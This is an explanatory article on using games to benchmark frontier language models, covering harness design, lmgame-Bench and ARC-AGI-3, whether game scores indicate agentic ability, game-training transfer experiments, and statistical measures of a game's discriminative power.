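# Games as benchmarks for frontier language models: what makes a game discriminative and where game benchmarks mislead

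## How a language model is tested on a game

A game benchmark for language models has a model play a game through text or pictures while a program keeps score. The games range from Sokoban, Tetris and Super Mario to chess, poker, Pokémon and puzzles invented for the test. Researchers use them to rank frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They also hope to learn about agentic capability, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by observing, acting and correcting course. Unlike an exam question, which takes one answer, a game takes dozens or thousands of moves, and each one changes the position the model faces next.

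A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot press a button or read a screen unaided, so a game test needs two more programs. The environment is the game, which takes an action and returns the next state. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, sends observations to the model, stores its memory, gives it access to tools and passes its moves to the game.

### One turn of play

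Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until they stand on marked squares. The player can push a box but never pull one, so some mistakes are permanent. RAGEN's *Sokoban Environment*, a documentation page for software that trains language models on multi-step tasks, contains this position:

```
######
#__P_#
#_XO_#
###__#
######
######
```

P is the player, X the box, O the target, # a wall and _ empty floor.

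A turn starts when the environment sends those six lines. The harness puts them in a prompt, the full text that goes to the model, along with anything else the model needs. A Sokoban prompt in *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) explains the symbols and the rule about pushing, lists the four possible moves, fixes the answer format and gives the number of moves left. The model then writes a reply, usually some reasoning followed by one or more moves. The harness extracts the moves and passes them to the environment, which applies them and returns a new board and a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. That Sokoban set-up gives a small penalty for an ordinary step and a positive reward for progress.

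In the run that RAGEN documents, the model first replied Left, Down, Up. Left moved the player one square, but the wall beneath the box blocked Down and the top wall blocked Up. The environment returned the updated board, and the model replied Left, Down, Right, which took the player round to the far side of the box and pushed it onto the target, ending the puzzle. The model used six moves, while the shortest solution, Left, Left, Down, Right, takes four. A score that counts moves would distinguish the two solutions, unlike one that counts only boxes on targets.

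The model could also have lost the puzzle in two moves. Moving Down and then Left would push the box into a corner, with walls to its left and below, and no later move could free it. Sokoban players call such a position a deadlock.

*LMGAME-BENCH* describes the loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. At turn $i$, the harness sends the model the current state $s_i$, the last $N$ turns as triples $(s_j, a_j, r_j)$ of state, action and reward, and a short written reflection on the play so far. The model replies with an action $a_i$. With $N = 1$, the second prompt of the example would contain the original board, the moves Left, Down, Up and their reward, perhaps a remark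 that Down had no effect, and the new board.

A Sokoban player can see the full state of the game, but other games hide part of it. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, and a Super Mario player sees only the stretch of level around Mario.

### The parts of a harness

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides a harness into perception, memory and reasoning, following Allen Newell's theory of human cognition. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) finds much the same parts across the literature, but groups perception with action.

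Perception is the form in which the model receives the game. The harness can send a screenshot, or it can read the positions of all objects from the game's program and send them as a text list. For the board above, the list would contain a player at (3,1), a box at (2,2) and a target at (3,2), counting columns and then rows from zero in the top left corner. Zhang and colleagues use a mixed form, drawing grid lines and coordinates over the screenshot so that the model misreads it less often. The choice affects what the test measures, because a model that fails from a screenshot may have planned badly or may have misread the board.

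Memory is necessary because a model, by default, retains nothing from one call to the next. The simplest kind repeats the recent boards and moves in each new prompt. A second kind adds reflections, which are short comments on what the last moves achieved. Zhang and colleagues prompt the playing model to reflect on its own last action. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, OpenAI's o3 model generates the reflections, so a weaker model playing with reflections switched on gets advice from a stronger one.

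Long games are difficult for either method because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A single picture in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has 4,096 cells, so a plain record of past pictures soon fills the available space. Some harnesses therefore compress the older part of the record, which engineers call compaction, or let the model keep notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings for this part of the harness, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that turns on compaction.

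The reasoning part is often just a switch that controls whether the model works through a long chain of thought before it answers.

A harness also has to deal with illegal moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately unhelpful chess harness. Each turn, the model receives the position in a compact standard notation and the list of moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it is told only that the move is invalid. It has three retries and loses the game on the fourth failure. The poker harness is more lenient. After a second illegal action in a row, it checks on the model's behalf if there is no bet to answer, and otherwise folds.

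The instructions given to the model also need careful design. The same team tells the models playing poker to maximise expected winnings, because without that instruction a model might reasonably play to protect its chips, and its results would understate its strength.

Real-time games pose a further problem because a model may think for a long time about one jump. Hu, Huo and colleagues pause Super Mario until the model replies, according to their slides *Lmgame Bench*. The model gives an action in a form such as "(jump, 10)", which means a jump lasting ten frames. It sees one image after the action ends. If Mario is in mid-air then, the image does not show how high he has jumped.

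### From chess programs to language models

Artificial intelligence researchers tested their programs on games long before language models existed. IBM's Deep Blue, which could play only chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could play only Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016.

A parallel line of work sought programs that could play many games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how the General Game Playing project of 2005 tested programs on games whose formal rules they had not seen before. The Arcade Learning Environment of 2013 put many Atari games behind one emulator with one fixed set of actions. It became a standard testbed for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a reward such as the score on the screen. Researchers could run the same learning method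 on dozens of games, but a program usually had to learn each game from scratch, over a very large number of attempts.

Developers train language models mainly on text, for general use, and a tester can describe a game in the prompt and immediately ask for a move. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced the Game Arena platform in August 2025, acknowledged that specialised programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every frontier model. Testing language models on chess is still useful because of what their play reveals about systems that were not built for the game.

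Games are also practical to test with because they have definite states, a fixed list of actions and a result that a program can check, and thousands of them already exist. SmartPlay, an early suite for language models, ranged from Rock-Paper-Scissors to Minecraft, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note in their history of the field.

### Four kinds of game test

Classic puzzle and arcade games are the most common test material. They take little compute to run, their rules are simple, and most readers know what good play looks like. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes PuzzleJAX, which turns puzzle descriptions in a small scripting language into more than 2,500 playable environments. *PlaySuite* (2026) collects 5,734 open-source games from the websites PyWeek and Itch.io. The model has to infer each game's mechanics and objective from what it sees and a little descriptive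 data. Because these games share no common score, *PlaySuite* uses a graded progress score, and it warns against reading the average as the fraction of a game completed.

In games between models, each model faces opponents instead of a fixed puzzle. Game Arena, which runs on the data science platform Kaggle, started with chess, heads-up poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which eight players talk, accuse and vote. In its language-model contests, the models play only each other, and every pair meets many times under the same conditions. Each pair plays 40 games in chess and 20,000 hands in poker, where luck plays a much larger part. A model's standing depends on which other models took part, and there is no maximum score.

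Some tests use long commercial games made for human players, often with a story and many hours of play. Pokémon is the usual choice. Hu and colleagues point out that it appears in the developers' reports on Claude 3.7, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI mentioned in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had beaten Pokémon FireRed. The result is usually a milestone reached or a game finished. One playthrough takes so many steps that it is expensive to repeat it often enough to measure how much the result depends on luck.

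Some benchmarks use newly made games because a model may have already read about existing ones. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and other models to propose more than 2,000 games. About 550 remained after the rules were turned into working programs, and 474 of those passed a final check for clear rules and solvability. Each has five difficulty levels. Because language models wrote these games, they may be more familiar to the models being tested than games designed by people would be. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, hired human game designers instead.

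The boundaries are loose. Chess is as classic as a game can be, and several suites mix old puzzles with commercial titles.

### lmgame-Bench and ARC-AGI-3

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, present a benchmark of six well-known games behind one common interface. Its distinctive feature is a harness whose perception, memory and reasoning parts a tester can switch on and off separately. The same model can thus play Sokoban from a bare screenshot, then with a list of object positions, then with memory added, and the tester can see what each part contributes. The benchmark also standardises its prompts with an automatic optimiser, because the wording of a prompt alone can shift results. Each game keeps its own score, in its own units:

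| Game | What the player does | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets | Boxes on targets over all levels, up to the first deadlock |
| Super Mario Bros. | Runs and jumps through scrolling levels | Distance covered before three lives run out |
| Tetris | Fits falling pieces into rows | One point per piece placed, ten per row cleared |
| 2048 | Slides and merges numbered tiles | Ten times the base-2 logarithm of the merged total |
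| Candy Crush | Swaps candies to form matching lines | Candies removed in 50 moves |
| Ace Attorney | Defends clients in court with evidence and questions | Correct actions before the fifth wrong decision |

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on 25 March 2026, leaves out most of the information given in the Sokoban prompt above. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes handmade, turn-based games without instructions, rules or stated goals. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some subset of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and the selection of one cell. Nothing moves between turns, so players are not penalised for thinking slowly. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers avoided letters,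 numbers, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games. That rules out Sokoban, but a Sokoban puzzle presented in this way would show the difficulty. A model would see coloured cells with no legend, and would have to find out which of them it controls, that another one slides when pushed, and which square to push it onto. At launch the prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and added little beyond the format of the reply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities tested as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline.

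The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through an outside interface, and 55 private games for a closed competition. *ARC-AGI-3* announced that official results would use no harness, although some software must still send the frames and return the moves. ARC Prize's current testing policy names two harnesses, whose results are reported separately. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compressing long histories. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes the public games as easier than the other two sets, but the policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set and predicts lower scores on them.

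## Does skill at games show agentic ability?

Researchers who test a model on Sokoban usually hope to learn how it would handle other long tasks, such as repairing a program or ordering the right product from an online shop. The argument for that inference has four premises, and its conclusion is by far the weakest part.

1. A program can check the outcome. Nobody has to judge whether a box stands on its target, whereas leaderboards that rely on human votes also reflect the voters' tastes, as Google pointed out when it launched Game Arena. Much work, however, comes without a checker. A client who orders a logo has to look at it, and finding out what the client will accept is part of the designer's job. A game with a fixed winning condition leaves that part out. Defenders can answer that software either passes its tests or fails them, so some valuable work does resemble a game in this respect.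 That is fair, but it limits the claim to work of that kind.

2. Good play takes perception, memory and planning. The trouble is that one score mixes all three, and the hard part of a game may not be the part the tester had in mind. In Super Mario, according to the *LMGAME-BENCH* slides, models could describe a pipe and plan to jump over it, but then chose the wrong length of jump. In Pokémon Red, the same team found the battles too easy and navigation from raw images too hard. Testers can reply that a modular harness helps to locate the failure. It remains unclear whether planning a route for a box has much in common with planning a software project.

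3. Fresh positions are cheap. A program can generate endless Sokoban boards, so a model cannot simply recall the solutions. But every new board is still Sokoban. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, distinguish new tasks of a familiar type, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon, from tasks with quite different tools and goals, such as mathematics after shopping. They write that much of the reported evidence for generalisation concerns familiar types of task, and *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about research on agents. Benchmark designers can respond with new games instead of new boards, as ARC Prize did, though a handmade game costs far more than a generated board.

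4. People provide a baseline. Human players show that a game is solvable and roughly how much effort it takes. The risk is that readers then carry over an inference that holds only for people. Someone who quickly works out an unfamiliar puzzle can usually also follow a contract or notice that a client is unhappy, because people tend to have these abilities together. Nothing guarantees the same bundle in a model. Still, the baseline is useful without that inference, since it rules out the excuse that the game was impossible.

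5. Therefore a high score shows ability that carries over to other work. All four premises could be true and this could still be false. They describe a convenient and well-controlled test, while carry-over is a further fact about models that somebody has to measure. The obvious counterexample is a program that plays superbly and can do nothing else. Defenders reply that language models get their skills from broad training, so their abilities should rise together.

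### Construct validity and the chess engine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its users think it measures. Its discriminative power is how reliably its scores separate models of different ability, relative to the noise between runs. A game can be high in one and low in the other.

A game league can rank players reliably without measuring agentic ability. Suppose a tester enters the chess engine Stockfish in a league with ten language models, and every pair plays a hundred games of chess. Stockfish wins, and when the tester reruns the league, Stockfish wins again and the order below it hardly changes. The league has excellent discriminative power, but it would be wrong as a ranking of agentic capability because it puts first a program that cannot read an email. Playing more games would make the ranking more precise but would not correct this error.

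Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which doesn't require anything like a general mind. People had expected a machine of Kasparov's strength to have something like one because, among humans, strong chess goes with years of study, patience and a good memory.

Stockfish arguably does not belong in the league. Among general-purpose models that have not been specially prepared for chess, the better player may well be the more capable model overall. But then the test's validity depends on which models take it. If a laboratory trained its next model on millions of chess games, the model would move up the table, but its other abilities might stay the same.

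The claim that skill at games shows agentic ability can mean two things. One is that models with higher game scores also do better at other work, whatever the reason. Researchers test this by comparing many models' scores on games and on other work. The other is that the same ability produces success at both, which researchers test by training a model on a game and checking whether it improves at other work.

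### Do the same models lead on games and on other tests?

The *LMGAME-BENCH* team made the comparison in 2025 with eight models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini. It ranked them on its games and on 20 established benchmarks of factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, visual reasoning, language and puzzles. For each pair of tests it then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

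$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Two tests that put the models in the same order have $\rho = 1$, and two that put them in opposite orders have $\rho = -1$. With eight models, swapping two neighbours lowers the figure from 1 to about 0.98.

Sokoban scores correlated strongly with scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Tetris and 2048 scores correlated with performance on pattern puzzles such as the *New York Times* game Connections, Candy Crush scores with coding, and Ace Attorney scores with a language benchmark. The analysis excluded Super Mario because its results varied too much between runs.

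The paper also tried to predict each game's ranking from a weighted sum of the models' ranks in five areas. For Sokoban, coding (2.21) and mathematics (2.16) had the largest weights, and the predictions correlated with the real ranking at 0.93. For Ace Attorney, language had by far the largest weight. The method failed on Super Mario and 2048, with correlations of only 0.30 and 0.25. The paper still lists 2048 among the games explained mainly by mathematics and coding, although the fitted weight for coding in 2048 is zero.

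These results are weaker evidence than the 0.93 suggests. A formula with five weights and an offset can closely fit the scores of eight models even if it reflects little real relationship. With eight models, two unrelated sets of scores have a rank correlation above about 0.74 or below about -0.74 one time in twenty. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives a hundred pairs, so about five correlations that strong would be expected even if none of the pairs were related. A second analysis in the paper, which breaks the table of scores into four underlying abilities, links Sokoban mostly to puzzle-solving and physical reasoning, and hardly at all to coding, which is prominent in the weighted sum.

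The choice of models matters even more. With the harness on, three of the eight models scored zero on Sokoban: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. These were the only three that do not work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Simply labelling each model as a reasoning model or not therefore gives a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the Sokoban ranking. Any benchmark on which reasoning models did well in early 2025 would have correlated strongly with Sokoban, whether or not it tested similar skills.

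The predictive version of the claim has some support, since someone choosing among those eight models could have learned something from their Sokoban scores. But almost all of the 20 benchmarks consist of questions with a single answer, so even a perfect correlation with them would not show agentic capability.

### Training on a game and testing elsewhere

Training experiments avoid part of this problem. If a model trains only on Sokoban and then gets better at shopping tasks, the improvement cannot be due to using a newer or larger model.

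*LMGAME-BENCH* trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning for 200 steps. One copy played Sokoban with a single box on a 6×6 board, and the other played Tetris on a 4×4 board with two kinds of block and no rotation. Both were then tested on other tasks. Blocksworld is a planning problem about stacking blocks, WebShop is a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a suitable product, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BIRD tests writing database queries. The table gives success rates in percent.

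| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban improved performance on Tetris and on block-stacking problems (Blocksworld) shown as grids, but not on the same block-stacking problems described in words. It did not improve performance on school mathematics, and performance on database queries fell. In the reverse experiment, training on GSM8K improved performance on GSM8K but gave little or no improvement on Sokoban or Blocksworld.

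Across the eight models, Sokoban scores correlated most closely with mathematics and coding scores, yet training on Sokoban improved neither. The likely explanation is that whatever made o3 a better model than GPT-4o improved its Sokoban and its mathematics separately.

The WebShop result is the most interesting one for agentic capability, because the task takes many steps and doesn't involve grids. However, the figures in the table come from prompts that told the model to write out its thoughts before acting. Without that instruction, the untrained model's success on WebShop rose from 7.0% to 37.9%, a far larger gain than Sokoban training had produced. Training still helped under the plainer prompt, but it added only four to six points. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from learning to handle the answer format. The result on the grid version of Blocksworld is more convincing,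 because the trained model's 29.5% beats the untrained model's score under either prompt.

Liu and colleagues, at Meta, also tested on WebShop but got the opposite result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four environments and tested it on the others, repeating every run three times. Because the model could barely do the WebShop task, they first gave it a short course of training on it. After 150 steps of Sokoban training, the model's success rate rose by 36 points on Sokoban but fell from 34.4% to 15.0% on WebShop and from 25.8% to 20.5% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The losses were smaller when they started from a version that had also been trained on example runs of the other three tasks. WebShop success, for example, fell from 38.3% to 34.0%.

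The two experiments may be less contradictory than they look. The Qwen model began at 7% on WebShop under a prompt that suited it badly, so its score could not fall far, whereas the Llama model had just learned a skill that further training could erase. In the Llama experiment, training on Sokoban preserved the other skills better than training on either of two more realistic tasks. Training on household chores cut WebShop success to 15.2%, and training on shopping cut success at chores to 10.8%. The researchers attribute Sokoban's advantage to its long plans and detailed descriptions of the board. Adding irrelevant detail to those descriptions during training reduced the loss on WebShop further. Because they used only four environments, the researchers call the evidence indicative.

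In a larger experiment, *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols. For comparison, they applied the same recipe to 100 mathematics problems and to 100 coding problems. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning problems, the original model got 56.0% right, the code-trained one 59.0%, the mathematics-trained one 62.3% and the game-trained one 63.5%. The lead over mathematics is small, but its 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points excludes zero. Eight of the 31 kinds of problem are themselves games, but game training also improved results on the other 23, from 48.5% to 58.1% with answers capped at about 8,000 tokens.

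The same game-trained model showed no clear gain on tasks less similar to the games. Its score on competition mathematics went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software over many turns, it went from 9.6% to 7.2%, with an interval from a loss of 4.8 points to no change. On a harder set of repairs it went from 8.0% to 8.9%, well within the noise. Software repair is the test here that most resembles agentic work, and training on 100 games did not improve it. The intervals cover a single trained model, so another training run might give different results.

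Other positive results concern exam questions. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, while a copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games reached only 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained just 2.0 points. That difference suggests that part of the larger gain came from teaching a base model to give complete, orderly answers, which many other kinds of training could also do. The *LMGAME-BENCH* slides also note that *SPIRAL* gives another of its models starting scores well below those its developer had published, and a low starting score makes an improvement look larger.

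Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model that reads images on Snake and on a puzzle about rotated objects. They report gains on visual mathematics questions, although this training included no worked solutions or equations. The prompts did include mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). The model's total score over seven unseen Atari games also rose, from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounted for 700 of the 998 points gained. The Pong score did not change, and the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

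Training on mathematics does not reliably transfer to other tasks either. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), it barely improved coding and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two models trained on the same mathematics data whose performance on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Transfer looks more reliable between similar kinds of work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks improved its scores on all six outside coding benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. One of these benchmarks consists of software projects that take many hours, far longer than anything in the training set, and the model completed five of its 20 projects, up from one before training. The paper concludes that the model mainly acquired "a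 way of finishing work", since it already had most of the knowledge.

Games should in principle teach agentic skills, since a player has to keep going, notice failed moves and check whether the goal is met. So far, though, experiments show skills transferring mostly between games, puzzles and short reasoning problems. The game-trained models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and most of them practised only a few simple games. It is not yet known whether a frontier model would learn more from a richer set.

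### GPT-5.6 Sol: open problems solved, puzzle games failed

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous question about networks. It also reported that the model had scored only 7.8% in the official test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained members of the public can solve.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the score, used a distinction that ARC-AGI's creator François Chollet often draws between crystallised intelligence, which is using what one has already learned, and fluid intelligence, which is working out something new. On that reading, the model had plenty of crystallised intelligence and little fluid intelligence. The mathematics fits that reading badly. Nobody had a proof of the conjecture for the model to recall, so it must have worked out a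 good deal that was new.

The harness explains much of the puzzle. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The model did not have this handicap when it proved a theorem. With other harnesses, it had also beaten Pokémon and the card game Slay the Spire.

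The mismatch shows that a low game score is poor evidence of low ability elsewhere. Anyone who had seen only the 7.8% would have badly underestimated the model. But the mismatch cannot refute the argument for games, which is only that high scores indicate ability. It also compares a game with mathematics, which doesn't require the model to act in a changing environment. A model might be brilliant at proofs and still be bad at pursuing a goal through a hundred small actions. Testing the argument would require a model with a very high game score and a measure of its practical work.

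### GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 21% on freelance projects

ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and at 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, computer-aided design and video animation. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's work without knowing which is which. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good, as the Chinese technology site DoNews explained in *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). The best system managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model whose release Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos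 models*, reported on 9 November 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Astra scored high on the games but satisfied the reviewers only one time in five, so a high game score does not guarantee ability at other work. ARC Prize would probably agree. It called Astra's result meaningful progress but declined to call the model a general intelligence, because the games in its benchmark have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and so lack the complexity of the real world.

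The gap between 99.9% and 20.8% means very little in itself, because the two benchmarks use different human baselines. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from ordinary people who had never seen the games, while the Remote Labor Index compares its results with the work of paid specialists. Most of the people who played ARC Prize's games would presumably do badly if asked to produce an architectural drawing or an animated film, but that would not show that they cannot pursue a goal. Some of Astra's failures on the Remote Labor Index may likewise come from a lack of specialist skill or from trouble with design software, and the score does not separate these from failures to plan or correct mistakes.

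Results from one model can't show whether game scores predict freelance scores. That would require both scores for many models, with the harnesses kept the same. ARC-AGI-3 is now poorly suited to such a study because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as Astra did, but the games could not measure whatever accounts for that difference when run with the harness that produced the 99.9% score.

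"Other work" also covers different kinds of tasks, and Astra's rank varies among them. In the same Anthropic table, Astra comes second of five models on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, with 65.5%, and second on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks, with 68.1%. It comes last on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, with 52.0%. Skill at games may carry over best to work with a clear test of success, which would fit the objection to the first premise. One model in a competitor's table is weak evidence for this, but it will be easy to check as more results appear.

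High scores on other benchmarks can also overstate how well models do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

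## What discriminative power is and how it is measured

A game can rank models only if the differences between their scores are large compared with the effect of luck on a single run. In 2048 each new tile appears in a random empty square, so the same model with the same prompt may score 3,500 in one game and 5,500 in the next. If another model averages 300 points more over three games, its lead may well be due to luck.

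### Spread between models and spread between runs

Suppose that each model has a long-run average score on some game, and that its score in any one run differs from that average by chance. Let $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ be the standard deviation of the long-run averages across the models in the comparison, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation of one model's scores from run to run. The game's discriminative power for those models is then

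$$D = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}$$

If $D$ is 2, the models differ from each other about twice as much as one model's runs differ among themselves. Averaging $n$ runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so a tester can make up for a low $D$ by running the game more times, but a game with half the $D$ needs four times as many runs.

In practice nobody knows the long-run averages. A tester has averages of $n$ runs, and part of the spread among those is luck, which has to be subtracted first. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed averages, then

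$$\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 \approx s^2 - \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}$$

The results that *LMGAME-BENCH* published in May 2025 are detailed enough for this calculation. Eight models played five of its games three times each with the harness on, which gives these values:

| Game | Spread between runs | Spread between models | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.9 boxes | 2.1 boxes | 2.3 |
| Candy Crush | 84 candies | 156 candies | 1.9 |
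| Tetris | 3.6 points | 4.6 points | 1.3 |
| 2048 (logarithmic score) | 5.1 points | 5.0 points | 1.0 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 754 units of distance | none detectable | 0 |

In Super Mario, luck alone would give the eight averages a standard deviation of about 435 units. The actual figure was 319, so the averages are no evidence that these models differ. Leaving out GPT-4.1, whose runs varied widely, doesn't change this result. OpenAI's o3 got much further than any of the eight, but it played only once. All five values of $D$ are rough, since three runs are too few to estimate a spread well.

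The benchmark measures separation with Glass's delta, a model's lead over random play divided by the standard deviation of random play. Across ten models and four games, delta averaged 3.3 with the harness and 0.75 without it. This measure helps show that models do better than chance, but it doesn't compare them with each other. In Super Mario with the harness, all eight models had a delta of at least 1.7, but the game still didn't separate them from each other.

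A game can also have a high $D$ and still fail to separate some models. Sokoban has the highest $D$ in the table, but it can't rank the four models that scored zero in every run.

### A hard game may separate nothing

A good test usually has some difficulty, but a difficult game does not necessarily discriminate between models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models on six small arcade games from General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a collection built for testing game-playing programs. Each model played five levels of each game five times. In Boulderdash, where the player digs through a cave for diamonds while avoiding rocks and enemies, none of the nine models won a game, so the win rates gave no basis for ranking them. In Escape, which was easier, win rates ranged from 0% for the two Llama models to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash.

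A score of 0% from 25 games doesn't prove that a model can never win. A model with a true win rate of 10% would lose 25 games in a row about 7% of the time. Detecting such small differences in ability would take far more games.

Boulderdash did not separate the language models, but it did separate three programs that plan by simulating future moves. Li and colleagues also tested these programs, which won 56%, 28% and 4% of their Boulderdash games. All three won every game of Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, while the language models' win rates on it ranged from 0% to 80%. Discriminative power therefore depends on both the game and the players being compared, and it can change when new models arrive.

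Games that are too easy also fail to separate models, a problem called saturation. In *ProxyWar* (2026), where language models write programs that play games, the models' rankings bunched together on noughts and crosses.

### The item response model

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes difficulty and discrimination with separate numbers. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a player wins a game, or answers a question correctly, as

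$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the player's ability, $b$ is the game's difficulty, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a player whose ability equals the difficulty wins half the time. The game's discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the chance of winning rises with ability. At $\theta = b$ the slope is $a/4$.

As an illustration, take two games of the same difficulty, $b = 1$, and four imaginary models:

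| Game | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 2$ | $\theta = 4$ | $\theta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, $a = 2$ | 12% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Flat, $a = 0.5$ | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% |

The first two models are equally far from the games' difficulty, one below and one above. On the steep game they win 12% and 88% of the time, and about eight plays each would usually be enough to show which is better. On the flat game they win 38% and 62% of the time, and reaching the same conclusion would take about seventy plays each.

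For the two strongest models the flat game is the better test, because both almost always win the steep one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this dependence on ability to choose questions for language models. A question's statistical information about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when the question's difficulty matches that ability. At $\theta = 1$ the steep game gives sixteen times as much information as the flat one, but at $\theta = 4$ only about a quarter as much.

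Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied the model to results from Atari games and GVGAI, treating each game as a test question and each program as a pupil. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so their method starts with a guess at the abilities, fits the games' parameters to it, uses those to improve the ability estimates, and repeats. They leave out the parameter for lucky guessing that some versions of the model include, because a player pressing random buttons should do badly in a video game.

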